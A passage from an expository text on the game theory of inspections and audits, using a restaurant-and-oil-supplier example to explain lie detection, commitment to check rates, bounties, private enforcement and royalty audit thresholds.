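Now suppose the supplier names the two best features without saying which is better. The restaurant checks one of them at random and again buys only if it is good. It buys 69 per cent of the time and gains 8.4 on average, so both sides do better. The restaurant now accepts every batch with two good features, up from two in three, but it also accepts half of the batches with only one good feature, up from one in three.

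The supplier would like to name only its best feature, which would pass the check seven times in eight, but the restaurant would then learn very little from a pass. This message works only at prices up to 40. At a price of 45, for example, the restaurant would do better to check a feature the supplier had not named. Ball and Gao prove that a seller can benefit from talking only if it benefits from naming its best few features.

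### When a check reveals a lie but not the truth

A fact-checker may be able to show that a politician misquoted a report without knowing how good the politician's policy is. Sadakane and Tam (2022) study this kind of check in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*. The facts can take any value between 0 and 1, the sender wants to look as good as possible, and the receiver wants an accurate estimate. In the restaurant example, the restaurant pays what it thinks the oil is worth. A costly check reveals whether the supplier's description was true, but if it was false, the check doesn't reveal the oil's real quality.

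Such checks can help the receiver only if the sender sometimes lies, since there is no reason to check claims that are always true. Some lying must therefore remain, as above, where one favourable claim in ten was a lie.

Sadakane and Tam find that lying and checking occur only if the cost of a check is low enough and the receiver does not initially expect too much of the sender. If most oil is excellent, a liar can look better than average only if most suppliers making the same claim are truthful, and the claim is then too likely to be true to be worth checking. The limit on the receiver's expectations rises to the top of the scale as the cost of a check falls to zero. Similarly, in the base-rate formula, checks stop when π is above 1 − C/D, which approaches 1 as C falls to zero.

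When all qualities are equally likely, the receiver's best equilibrium divides suppliers into three groups. Those with the best oil describe it precisely and truthfully. Those with the worst oil copy these descriptions, and the receiver checks such descriptions at random. Those in the middle make a vague but true claim, such as "my oil is of medium quality". The receiver never checks this claim because the oils it covers are too similar to justify the cost of a check.

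In this equilibrium, what the receiver learns from checks is worth exactly what the checks cost. The receiver gains only through deterrence, as the risk of being caught keeps the middle group honest. Likewise, what the restaurant learns from its tests only covers their cost. It benefits because the prospect of a test stops strategic suppliers from lying about every bad batch.

Checks can be worth more than they cost if the sender does not know how expensive they are for the receiver. In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025), each receiver has a private cost of checking, like the restaurants whose test costs varied from 0 to 50. Receivers check only when their cost is below the value of the information, so on average they gain from checking. Senders above a quality threshold tell the truth, and those below it lie by copying them. Except in a borderline case, liars use every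 description that truthful senders use, and receivers sometimes check each one. The middle group's vague, unchecked claim does not appear in this model.

With three equally likely qualities, Shaver finds that the lowest-quality sender keeps lying even when checks become almost free and the receiver checks nearly every claim. In the restaurant example, by contrast, a cheaper test reduces lying and leaves the check rate unchanged.

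The difference comes from the penalty. At worst, a caught sender in Shaver's model is treated as the lowest quality, which is how the lowest-quality sender would have been treated if it had told the truth. In the notation used here, F is zero for that sender, so the deterrent check rate G/(G + F) is 1, and any lower rate makes lying worthwhile. A supplier of middling oil can lose by lying, because a receiver that catches it cannot tell it apart from the worst suppliers and treats it like them.

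This penalty exists only because the check does not reveal the true quality. Sadakane and Tam show that the receiver does better with their lie detector than with a test that costs the same and reveals everything. With the second test, a supplier of middling oil who claims it is excellent gets the middling price if caught, the same price it would have got by being honest. Every supplier might as well exaggerate, so the claims become worthless. The restaurant's test also reveals everything, but it still deters lying because a caught supplier loses 60 from the return and the lost business. If the supplier could take the lower price and carry on, only a test of every favourable claim would remove its reason to lie.

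## Announcing the check rate in advance

In the games so far, the restaurant decided whether to test each case when it arrived. Testing was worthwhile only if the supplier sometimes cheated, so some cheating remained. This changes if the restaurant can make a *commitment*, meaning that it announces a check rate before the supplier chooses its oil and cannot change that rate afterwards. This section uses the original game, in which a strategic supplier decides what goes into the bottles.

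### What a binding announcement is worth

Suppose first that the supplier is certainly strategic, so it cheats if the announced rate ρ is below 0.4 and is honest above it. The restaurant's average loss is 100 − 90ρ at rates below 0.4 and 10ρ at rates above it. The loss falls from 64 to 4 as the rate passes 0.4, then rises again because further tests add cost without preventing any more cheating. The best announcement is ρ* = 0.4, which costs ρ*C = 4 per case.

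Without commitment, the restaurant tests at the same rate but loses 10. The extra loss of 6 comes from bad oil it serves untested, which commitment prevents. The supplier averages 0 in both games, so commitment leaves it no worse off.

The rate that deters a strategic supplier does not depend on λ, so deterrence costs 4 at every belief. The alternative is to test nothing and lose (1 − λ)L. The two are equal at

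λ = 1 − ρ*C/L = 1 − 4/100 = 0.96.

| Belief in honesty λ | Check rate without commitment | Loss | Check rate with commitment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the restaurant puts the probability that a supplier is honest between 0.9 and 0.96, it tests only if it has committed to a check rate in advance. At 0.95, 100 untested deliveries would include 5 bad cases and cost 500. A single test isn't worth its cost of 10, but promising 40 tests costs 400 and prevents all five bad cases.

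An uncommitted receiver's cutoff depends on D, the amount a successful check recovers, while a committed receiver's depends on L, because deterrence prevents the whole loss. If a test recovered only 40 of the 100, the uncommitted cutoff would fall to 0.75 and the loss below it would rise to 25. The committed restaurant would still lose 4, provided the supplier's gain and penalty stayed the same. Against a supplier known to be strategic, commitment would reduce the restaurant's loss from 100 to 80 even if the test cost 200, twice the most it could recover.

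### The tie at exactly 40 per cent

At a rate of exactly 40 per cent, the supplier is indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the calculation assumed it would be honest. If it cheated, the restaurant would lose 64 instead of 4. The restaurant can avoid this risk by announcing 41 per cent. Cheating then costs the supplier 1 on average, and the tests cost the restaurant 4.1. A rate of 40.1 per cent would also deter cheating, and the tests would cost 4.01.

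Maschler simply assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector. Von Stengel justifies this assumption. If the inspectee cheated when indifferent, the inspector would raise the announced rate slightly, but an even smaller increase would always be better, so there would be no best rate to announce and no equilibrium.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, make the opposite assumption, that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one of their examples, half of all applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and an audited liar forfeits 4. If the auditor checks exactly a quarter of the higher claims, the first group is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so they all lie and the auditor's payoff is 0.25. At any higher rate they tell the truth, and the payoff approaches 1.875 as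 the rate falls toward a quarter, but never reaches it.

A receiver needs a wider margin if it does not know the sender's gain. If the gain could be anything from 0 to 80, as before, deterring every strategic supplier takes a rate of 57 per cent and costs 5.7 per case, still well below 10. Setting the rate too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. In the basic example, announcing 39 per cent instead of 41 raises the loss from 4.1 to about 65.

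### The inspector as leader

In game theory, the *leader* is the player who commits first, while the other watches and responds. Maschler gave this role to the inspector because the other player has already promised to obey and cannot openly threaten to break the promise. If a supplier known to be strategic could instead commit to cheating in slightly under 10 per cent of cases, the restaurant would never test it, and the supplier would earn almost 4 per case at the restaurant's expense.

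Von Stengel's inspector commits with a "roulette wheel", a device that decides each period whether to inspect, with a probability that the inspectee can verify. The number of inspections is limited, as in Dresher's game. Suppose there are two nights and one search. If a run succeeds, the smuggler gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the smuggler is caught, the smuggler loses 1 and the inspector loses ½. The inspector searches on the first night with probability ⅓, with or without commitment. Without commitment, the smuggler runs on the first night with probability ⅔, and the inspector loses ⅔ on average. With commitment, the smuggler stays at home on the first night and runs on the second only if the inspector has used up the search, so the inspector's average loss falls to ⅓. The smuggler gains ⅓ on average in both games.

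The same pattern holds for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. The inspectee obeys as long as any inspections remain and then breaks the rules as often as it can. Nobody is caught, so it doesn't matter how badly a detected violation would hurt the inspector. Unlike the restaurant, this inspector cannot prevent all cheating, because the inspections run out.

### Costly state verification

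In finance, economists studied commitment to checking through loan contracts. Ahmadzadeh (2023) reviews this work in *Costly state verification with ex post participation constraint*. In these models, a principal can learn an agent's private information only by paying for it. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a lender finances a project whose income only the borrower sees, and the contract fixes in advance which reports the lender will audit. Under the best contract, the lender audits every report of income below a threshold. This resembles ordinary debt, where nobody inspects the books of a borrower who pays in full. The contract gives borrowers no reason to lie, so the audits find no lies, but the lender still has to carry them out.

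Townsend, and Gale and Hellwig (1985), considered only audits that happen for certain or not at all. Under that restriction the restaurant would gain nothing from commitment, because testing every case costs 10, the same as its loss without commitment. The saving comes from committing to test at random. Border and Sobel (1987) allowed random audits and found that the chance of an audit should fall as the agent's wealth rises. Mookherjee and Png (1989) found that when the borrower dislikes risk, the best contract uses random audits.

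### Why an announcement alone is not enough

Once the announcement deters cheating, all 40 tests in every 100 cases find good oil, and the restaurant wastes 10 on each. It would therefore do better to skip the test when the bottles arrive. A supplier who expects this ignores the announcement, and the two return to the old equilibrium.

Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, studied insurers who cannot tell honest policyholders from opportunists. If insurers cannot commit to auditing claims, honest policyholders are worse off, and the loss can be large enough to shut the market down. The restaurant example shows how this can happen. Suppose the restaurant can refuse to buy, honest oil is worth 50 to it, and a test costs 40. Without commitment, it refuses every supplier it thinks is less than two-thirds likely to be honest, including those who are honest. With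 commitment, it buys from all of them, tests 40 per cent of cases and gains 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 34 per case.

Lack of commitment does the most harm when most claims are true. When the supplier reports on batches whose quality it cannot change, a restaurant that has not committed to a check rate never tests if 90 per cent of batches are good. A committed restaurant would test 36 of the 90 true claims in every 100 batches, at a cost of 360, to prevent up to 10 lies that would cost it 1,000 in total. It would do this for any supplier it thinks is less than 64 per cent likely to be honest. Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, restate a rule of the same form from Picard for insurers who can commit. These insurers audit if checking the true claims costs less than paying the false ones.

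In the restaurant's game, the check rate is 40 per cent with or without commitment. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) found that a principal who cannot commit audits more often than one who can. His principal also writes the contract, and asks a producer with high costs to produce more than the principal would ask for if it knew those costs. The contract has to give the principal a reason to audit and the agent a reason to comply. The restaurant's game can illustrate how a larger order does this. If doubling the order doubles the supplier's gain to 80 and the value of detection to 200, while the penalty stays at 60, the check rate rises to 57 per cent and cheating falls to 5 per cent.

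### Ways to bind the receiver

One remedy is to give the decision to somebody else. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit only to the overall figures of its tax audit policy, because the public cannot verify how it divides its audits. Such a government can do as well as a fully committed one if it delegates the policy to a manager whose pay depends on those figures. The restaurant could likewise pay a laboratory to test 40 of every 100 deliveries. The pay must not depend on finding bad oil, because the laboratory would then earn nothing once deterrence worked. The supplier must also be able to see that the contract is in force and that the restaurant cannot secretly cancel it.

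Picard's own remedy is a common agency that takes over monitoring costs and is funded by its members. Suppose each test costs 10 and an association of restaurants pays 9 of that. A member then tests whenever more than 1 per cent of cases are bad, so cheating settles at 1 per cent. Each member loses 1 per case, including what it pays for tests itself, and contributes 3.6 per case to the association. The total of 4.6 is close to the committed restaurant's 4. A member's contribution must not depend on how many tests it orders, or the subsidy would not make its next test any cheaper. Lang and Wambach observe that insurers rarely use such agencies.

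A receiver can also pay for its checks in advance. If the restaurant buys 40 non-refundable tests, using one costs nothing more, so it has no reason to skip any. The difficulty is deciding how many to buy. Suppose 100 strategic suppliers each report on one batch, and 70 of the batches are good. If every supplier is truthful, 28 tests are enough to check 40 per cent of favourable claims. But if all 30 suppliers with bad batches lie, there are 100 favourable claims, the 28 tests cover only 28 per cent of them, and lying is profitable. Universal honesty and mass lying are therefore both equilibria. With 40 tests, the restaurant can check 40 per cent of claims even if all 30 lie, and a slightly larger budget rules out mass lying.

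Das and colleagues derive this threshold for any number of possible reports. If the budget is at or below the threshold, it is an equilibrium for everybody to claim the highest payment, however the auditor uses its audits. A safe budget therefore leaves some tests unused when suppliers are honest. Yim (2009), in *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, looks for the smallest budget that achieves a target audit rate when the auditor can choose its sample after seeing warning signs, such as suspicious reports. He proposes a form of random sampling that is nearly as good as any other rule when there are many inspectees.

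Published rules need an outsider who can confirm that the receiver follows them. Insurers could ask an industry association to verify their audit rates, but Lang and Wambach find that few do. Insurers often score claims for signs of fraud and refer those with certain red flags to a special unit. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* shows that this is the best audit policy in its model, but that it deters fraud only if the insurer commits to it. A rule designed to deter fraud will refer some claims that cost more to investigate than the investigation recovers, and an insurer free to choose would not investigate them.

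Lang and Wambach also argue that secrecy can be better than a published rate, because people who dislike unknown odds treat a vague risk of an audit as larger than it is. In their model, a claimant facing a true rate p acts as if it were (1 − A)p + A, where A measures both the dislike and the vagueness. With A = 0.2, an undisclosed rate of 25 per cent would deter as well as a published rate of 40 per cent. One insurance executive told them that publishing detailed figures might encourage more people to try fraud. But secrecy does not give the insurer a reason to carry out audits, and some fraud remains in every equilibrium without commitment that they describe.

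Rules also prevent the receiver from using what it notices on the day. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares verification of company audits by a reviewer, who can use private information but cannot commit, with verification by an inspector, who can commit resources in advance but has no such information. The restaurant faces a similar choice if the cost of a test varies from 0 to 50 from day to day. Without commitment it loses 16 per case. Testing 40 per cent of deliveries, chosen by lot, costs 10 per case because the average test costs 25. If the restaurant promises only to test 40 deliveries in every 100, it can test on the cheapest days and spend 4 per case. The looser promise is better for the restaurant unless the supplier can guess which days are busy.

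Sometimes committing to part of the policy is enough. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a principal awards grants to researchers who know the smallest budget their project needs. With full commitment, the principal caps the budgets of cheap projects without inspecting them, inspects the middling ones and excludes the most expensive. Without commitment, it inspects some cheap projects needlessly and excludes some middling ones. If inspections are not too expensive, committing only to inspect whenever a researcher asks is as good as full commitment. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich 2017) adds a mediator for a principal who cannot commit to an audit rate. The agent reports to the mediator, who picks a contract partly at random, and the principal sees the contract but not the report. The principal therefore stays uncertain about the agent, which can make an audit worthwhile.

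Reputation can replace a contract if the restaurant expects to deal with suppliers for a long time. Suppose that suppliers can see every result of its roulette wheel, and that they never believe the restaurant again if it skips a test that the wheel calls for. Skipping saves 10 today but raises the restaurant's loss from 4 to 10 on every later delivery. The restaurant keeps its word if it values each delivery at least 62.5 per cent as much as the one before. If suppliers can see only whether a test took place, reputation is much weaker. Most deliveries go untested, so it takes a long record to tell a 40 per cent rate from a 30 per cent one.

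### What a larger penalty does under commitment

Without commitment, raising the penalty from 60 to 160 halved the check rate but left cheating and the restaurant's loss unchanged. With commitment, the higher penalty also halves the check rate, but the restaurant's cost falls from 4 to 2 per case and its belief cutoff rises from 0.96 to 0.98. Cheating also falls, because the restaurant now tests strategic suppliers with trust between those two values, who previously went untested and cheated every time.

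Das and colleagues prove more generally that neither the auditor nor society as a whole can be worse off when penalties rise or audits become cheaper. When penalties rise, the auditor can cut each audit rate in proportion. This keeps everyone's incentives the same and reduces spending on audits. The result also holds for an auditor who collects the penalties, because it collects the same amount on average from fewer audits. However, a receiver who profits from catching cheats may not want to deter them all, as the next section discusses.

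Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to enormous penalties and very few checks, a conclusion that Ahmadzadeh traces to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Ahmadzadeh points out that it assumes the receiver can enforce such penalties. The announced rate must also be credible. With a penalty of 960, the restaurant would need to test only 4 per cent of cases, at a cost of 0.4 per case. But suppliers would find it very hard to tell that rate from no testing at all, so the restaurant would depend even more on a contract or an outside body that could confirm the rate.

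## Paying the receiver when cheating is found

In most of the examples so far, a restaurant that catches its supplier cheating recovers only its loss. Many contracts and laws add a fine, a bounty or the price of the check. This extra payment is the compensation K.

The value of detection is D = R + K, where R is recovery and K is compensation. A test that recovers 40 and brings 60 in compensation therefore gives the restaurant the same reason to test as one that recovers 100. Recovery cannot exceed the loss L, but compensation has no upper limit and anyone can pay it. Once K exceeds the test's cost of 10, the restaurant is better off catching a cheat than receiving honest oil untested.

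### One payment, two possible payers

If K is 100, then D is 200, and the break-even cheating rate halves to 10/200, or 5 per cent. The belief cutoff rises to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Both results depend only on the restaurant's payoffs, so they hold whoever pays.

The check rate depends on the supplier's payoffs, so it matters who pays the restaurant. If an outsider such as a trade association pays, the supplier's penalty stays at 60 and the restaurant still tests 40 per cent of cases. If the cheating supplier pays, its penalty rises to 160 and the check rate falls to 40/(40 + 160), or 20 per cent.

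The table compares these arrangements at beliefs below 0.9. The last row shows the fine from the penalty paradox, which the supplier pays but the restaurant does not receive.

| Arrangement | Check rate | Overall cheating rate | Belief cutoff | Cheats caught per 100 cases | Bad cases served per 100 | Restaurant's loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.4 | 10% | 0.90 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
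| Outsider pays the restaurant 100 | 0.4 | 5% | 0.95 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Supplier pays the restaurant 100 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Supplier pays 100 to somebody else | 0.2 | 10% | 0.90 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Paying the restaurant when it catches cheating makes catches rarer, because the supplier expects the restaurant to be keener to check and so cheats less. In general, each player's incentives change only the other's behaviour. Rauhut (2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect" and tests it in the laboratory in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*. If the supplier makes the payment, both players' incentives change, so the supplier cheats less and the restaurant checks less.

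An outsider pays little per case even if the bounty is large. At K = 100 it pays for 2 catches in every 100 cases, or 2 per case. A bounty of 900 would cut cheating to 1 per cent and cost the outsider 3.6 per case, while the restaurant would lose 1. Picard's common agency produced the same figures by paying nine-tenths of the price of each test. In this game, a bounty and a subsidy for tests have the same effect. Paying half the price of every test, for example, cuts cheating to 5 per cent and costs the outsider 2 per case, as a bounty of 100 does. The effects differ if the receiver can commit to a check rate or colludes with the sender, or if checks raise false alarms.

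### Why the effect on checks depends on trust

Compensation moves the belief cutoff, so it can start checks where there were none before.

| Belief in honesty λ | No compensation | Outsider pays 100 | Supplier pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Between 0.90 and 0.95 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a restaurant is 92 per cent sure that its supplier is honest, then without compensation it never tests, a strategic supplier always cheats, and 8 cases in 100 are bad. With compensation of 100, the restaurant starts to test, a strategic supplier cheats only 62.5 per cent of the time, and 5 cases in 100 are bad.

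This makes averages misleading. Suppose a restaurant trusts half of its suppliers 80 per cent and the other half 92 per cent, and adds a clause to its contracts that makes cheats pay it 100. Before the clause, it tested 40 per cent of deliveries from the less trusted half and none from the others. Afterwards, it tests 20 per cent from both. The overall check rate stays at 20 per cent, so anyone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the clause did nothing, although the share of bad cases has fallen from 9 to 5 per cent.

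### When a committed receiver prefers to let the sender cheat

Suppose now that the restaurant can bind itself to an announced check rate, and that an outsider pays the compensation. If the restaurant announces slightly more than 40 per cent, nobody cheats and the tests cost it about 4 per case. If it announces slightly less, every strategic supplier cheats, and the restaurant catches about 40 per cent of them. It then loses L on each strategic supplier but gets back ρ*D on average, so it prefers the lower rate if

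ρ*D > L.

When a check recovers the whole loss, D is L + K. Substituting ρ* = G/(G + F) and solving for K gives

K > LF/G = 100 × 60/40 = 150.

The belief λ does not appear, because the restaurant runs about the same number of tests on honest suppliers either way.

With a bounty of 200 and a supplier known to be strategic, the restaurant loses 4.1 per case if it announces a testing rate of 41 per cent and earns 13.1 if it announces 39 per cent. At 39 per cent, every delivery is bad and the outsider pays 78 per case. Without commitment, the same bounty would have cut cheating to 3.3 per cent. A restaurant free to choose would test every delivery from a supplier who always cheated, and the supplier would stop. Commitment lets the restaurant promise a testing rate low enough that the supplier keeps cheating.

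Andreozzi's result that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations applies here because his inspector moves first. Tsebelis's advice to make checks more rewarding assumes that both sides move at the same time.

The jump at 150 becomes gradual if suppliers' gains differ. Suppose again that a strategic supplier's gain is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 80. The table shows the restaurant's best announced rate when all suppliers are strategic, next to the equilibrium without an announcement.

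| Bounty K from an outsider | Announced check rate | Suppliers who cheat | Check rate without commitment | Suppliers who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 53% | 15% | 56% | 5% |
| 200 | 46% | 36% | 56% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 43% | 43% | 57% | 2.5% |

A committed restaurant starts to let some suppliers cheat once the bounty passes about 71, well before it would in the simpler example.

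If the cheating supplier pays, a larger K also raises the supplier's penalty and lowers the check rate that deters it. The condition ρ*D > L then becomes

K(G − L) > LF.

When G is no larger than L, the left side is zero or negative, so no payment satisfies the condition. All the restaurant's income from cheating now has to come out of the supplier's gain, and a gain of 40 cannot cover a loss of 100. If the supplier gained 120 from cheating, the restaurant would prefer to be cheated once K exceeded 100 × 60/20 = 300. Cheap oil would then raise their combined payoff, and the payment would work like a price the supplier pays for using it.

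### Enforcement for profit

Legal economists have debated a much larger version of this arrangement, in which enforcers have no stake in the offence and work only for the reward. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) started the debate. According to *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), Becker and Stigler proposed that private people and firms should investigate violations, catch offenders and prosecute them. A successful enforcer would keep the whole fine, and an unsuccessful one would reimburse the defendant's legal expenses. Landes and Posner add that England enforced much of its criminal and regulatory law in roughly this way for centuries, with bounties for convictions and fines that the Crown shared with the enforcer, before gradually abandoning the system in the nineteenth century.

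Landes and Posner objected that private enforcers would do too much. A government sets a fine far above the harm of an offence so that it can catch fewer offenders and still deter the rest. Private enforcers respond to a high fine by spending more on catching people, so the chance of conviction rises when the government wants it to fall. The restaurant's check rate instead falls from 40 to 20 per cent when suppliers caught cheating have to pay it 100. The results differ because enforcers in Landes and Posner's model spend money on known offences, and spending more on each one raises the chance of a conviction. The restaurant does not know which deliveries are bad, so most of its spending goes on good ones, and it cuts back when cheating becomes rare.

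Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, argued that private enforcers would often do too little, because they must cover their costs from fines and there are few fines to collect once deterrence works. If an offence does enough harm, it is worth spending more on deterrence than the fines bring in, which no private firm will do. Public enforcement is then better even if it costs much more.

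Polinsky also asked whether the government could correct this by paying enforcers a bounty different from the fine. It can if many firms compete, because each firm takes the number of offenders as given, but not if one firm does all the enforcement, because that firm knows that checking more will leave it fewer offenders to catch. In Polinsky's numerical example, the single firm never catches more than half of offenders, however large the bounty, and at that rate half the population offends. The competing firms behave like a restaurant that cannot commit to a checking rate, while the single firm behaves like one that sets its rate first.

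An employer who pays an inspector per catch may not be able to tell how well the inspector is doing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) studies an authority that can count detected offenders but cannot see how hard the inspector looked or how many offenders escaped. The same count can come from a strict inspector who catches most of a few offenders or a lax one who catches a few of many. For example, when suppliers' gains from cheating range from 0 to 80, an inspector who tests 20 per cent of deliveries faces cheating by 81 per cent of strategic suppliers, and one who tests 46 per cent faces cheating by about 35 per cent. Both catch about 16 cheats in 100 deliveries. The lax inspector does less than half the work for the same reward, so no payment based on catches will persuade an inspector with no other motive to choose the higher rate.

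An inspector catches the most cheats by checking about 35 per cent of deliveries, and a larger reward moves every inspector who sets the rate first closer to that figure. Someone with no stake in the oil would test 23 per cent of deliveries for a bounty of 20 and 33 per cent for a bounty of 100. The restaurant, which loses 100 every time it misses a cheat, tests 57 per cent without a bounty and fewer as the bounty grows. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove more generally that rewards make inspectors who care little about offences check more, and those who care strongly check less.

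They also find that a harsher penalty can reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest check rate that an inspector paid per catch will choose. Doubling the supplier's penalty to 120 lowers that rate from 35 to 23 per cent. In this example, cheating at the highest rate still falls slightly, from 60 to 56 per cent, but it can rise if the gains from cheating are distributed differently.

### Bribes and staged offences

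If a cheat pays more than the person who caught it receives, both can gain by settling privately. Suppose a caught supplier owes its trade association 100, of which the restaurant gets 40. Any private payment between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than a report would. Becker and Stigler criticised public enforcement because officers usually gain less from a conviction than the offender loses, which invites bribes. Landes and Posner noted that a tax on private enforcers' rewards would create the same gap, which weakens this argument against public enforcement.

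Settlements can reduce cheating. If the restaurant and the supplier settle for 70, K rises from 40 to 70 and the supplier's total penalty falls from 160 to 130. If the restaurant can't commit to a testing rate, it tests 24 per cent of cases instead of 20, and cheating falls from 7.1 to 5.9 per cent because the restaurant gains more from catching a cheat. A restaurant that can commit only loses from the settlement, because it needs more tests to deter the supplier.

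Money from an outsider removes the temptation to settle if it is larger than what the supplier would pay for silence, but it can also tempt the two to stage an offence. Suppose the supplier sends cheap oil on purpose, and the restaurant tests it and claims a bounty K of 100. The supplier loses 60 and the restaurant gains 90, which leaves them 30 to share. Staging an offence is profitable whenever K is greater than F + C, which is 70 here. If the supplier pays the compensation instead, the two together always lose by staging an offence.

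Landes and Posner describe a version that needs no partner. A thief takes $10 at a time and has a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 punishment, which costs him $10 per theft on average. If he can turn himself in whenever an enforcer gets close, he gets the fine back as the reward. Even if he then has to give back the $10, his average cost falls to 10 cents per theft.

### When false alarms pay

Suppose a test sometimes condemns good oil and the restaurant collects compensation anyway. Let α be the probability of this when the oil is good. In the earlier example, where this probability was a, a false alarm brought the restaurant nothing. Assume for now that it also costs the restaurant nothing. The net gain from checking is

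qD + (1 − q)αK − C.

If the partner is certainly honest, q is zero and the gain from checking is αK − C, instead of the −C that ruled out checks at high trust. Checking even this partner is worthwhile if αK is greater than C.

With α = 0.05 and K = 100, false alarms bring in 5 per test on honest suppliers, half the price of the test. The break-even cheating rate falls to (10 − 5)/(200 − 5), or 2.6 per cent, and the cutoff rises to 0.974. With K = 200, false alarms cover the full price of the test and the cutoff reaches 1. With K = 300, they bring in 15, so the restaurant earns 5 per test even from a supplier it knows to be honest, and the cutoff disappears. If each false alarm also cost the restaurant a good case worth 50, it would still earn 2.5 per test.

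The restaurant then tests every case and strategic suppliers stop cheating, so its entire profit comes from accusations it knows are false. If suppliers pay the 300 on top of their penalty of 60, each honest delivery costs them 0.05 × 360 = 18 on average. If an outsider pays the 300, it spends an average of 0.05 × 300 = 15 per delivery, even though strategic suppliers no longer cheat. A subsidy for tests does not have this effect as long as the restaurant still pays something for each test.

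In these calculations α is a property of the test, but enforcers can also raise it themselves. Polinsky noted that paying enforcers more than the fine gives them a reason to fabricate offences. Landes and Posner listed other abuses: prosecuting an innocent person for a real crime, encouraging someone to commit a crime, and waiting for a planned crime to happen because a completed one carries a heavier penalty. They doubted that these abuses would be more common under private than public enforcement. Proving a true claim is usually cheaper than proving a false one, so framing people would normally be a poor investment.

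Becker and Stigler's rule that enforcers who lose a case reimburse the defendant also works against false accusations. In the example with K = 300, suppose the restaurant has to pay the supplier 20 whenever a test finds nothing. Testing a supplier who is certain to be honest then loses the restaurant 14 on average, so there is again a cutoff, at a belief of about 0.965.

Penalties for mistakes can be too strong, however. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models police officers who face both rewards for success and penalties for wrongful arrest. Stronger penalties reduce wrongful arrests but can increase crime. Weak penalties also weaken deterrence because they lead to careless investigations, so when officers start with very little accountability, more of it reduces both crime and false convictions.

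### Who pays for a royalty audit

Royalty contracts often compensate the receiver by making a payer who underpaid cover the cost of the audit. A section of the United States federal regulations, eCFR's *Auditing payments and distributions*, covers royalties that licensees pay to a collective, which distributes them to copyright owners and performers. As of August 2026, the collective may audit a licensee once a year, for any of the previous three calendar years, but may audit each calendar year only once. A licensee found to have underpaid owes the difference with interest. The collective pays for the audit unless the auditor finds a net underpayment of 10 per cent or more, in which case the licensee pays the reasonable cost.

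Here R is the missing royalty, and K equals C above the threshold and zero below it. Suppose a licensee owes $100,000 a year, and one audit of all three years costs $15,000 and finds any underpayment. Assume the interest only makes up for the delay, and ignore other consequences such as losing the licence.

| Share underpaid | Amount hidden over three years | Chance of cheating that justifies an audit, without the refund | The same, with the refund | Audit rate that makes honesty as good as cheating |
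|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $27,000 | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| 12% | $36,000 | 42% | 29% | 71% |
| 20% | $60,000 | 25% | 20% | 80% |

The refund gives the collective more reason to audit when it suspects a large underpayment, but it does little to deter the licensee. A licensee who hides 20 per cent stands to gain $60,000 or lose $15,000, so only very frequent audits would deter it. One who hides 9 per cent loses nothing if caught. If a licensee expects an audit with a probability above 37.5 per cent, it does better to hide 9 per cent than 12, because the extra $9,000 is not worth the risk of having to pay the audit bill. Deliberate underpayments of moderate size should therefore cluster just below the threshold.

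The threshold protects honest licensees who make mistakes. Without it, a $100 mistake could cost a licensee $15,000. Two other clauses limit false findings. The auditor may not work for a contingency fee, and so earns nothing extra by finding an underpayment. The auditor must also discuss tentative findings with the licensee before reporting them, unless there is reason to suspect fraud and discussing them would harm the investigation.

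A refund also avoids the two failures of large bounties. Since K is never more than C, αK cannot exceed C, so false alarms alone never make it profitable to audit a licensee who is certainly honest. The collective loses exactly what the licensee hides, so G equals L, and a collective that announced its audit rate could not profit by letting licensees cheat.

The word "net" is a recent addition to the rule. In the January 2025 version in FindLaw's *Auditing payments and distributions*, the licensee paid after any "underpayment of 10% or more". Now overpayments count against underpayments, so a licensee who underpays by 12 per cent and overpays by 3 per cent falls below the threshold. The Copyright Royalty Judges (2026), the federal officials who issue these rules, used the same net clause for another class of payors.

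Private licences set lower thresholds. In a university licence in Law Insider's *Common use of Records; Audits Clause in Contracts*, a licensee who underpays by more than 5 per cent in any twelve months pays for the audit, plus interest of 10 per cent a year. At 5 per cent or less, it pays only the difference. A licensee who hides 4 per cent therefore gets an interest-free loan even if the university catches it, so the penalty F is slightly negative and no audit rate can deter the underpayment.

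The University of Florida Research Foundation's clause, in Law Insider's *Common use of Record Keeping Clause in Contracts*, charges interest on any shortfall and makes the licensee pay the foundation's audit expenses if the shortfall exceeds 3 per cent. With the royalties in the example, a licensee could hide only about $9,000 over three years without risking having to pay for the audit. An audit costs more than that, so the foundation would not audit to recover that sum alone.

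## Changing the check rate as the relationship goes on

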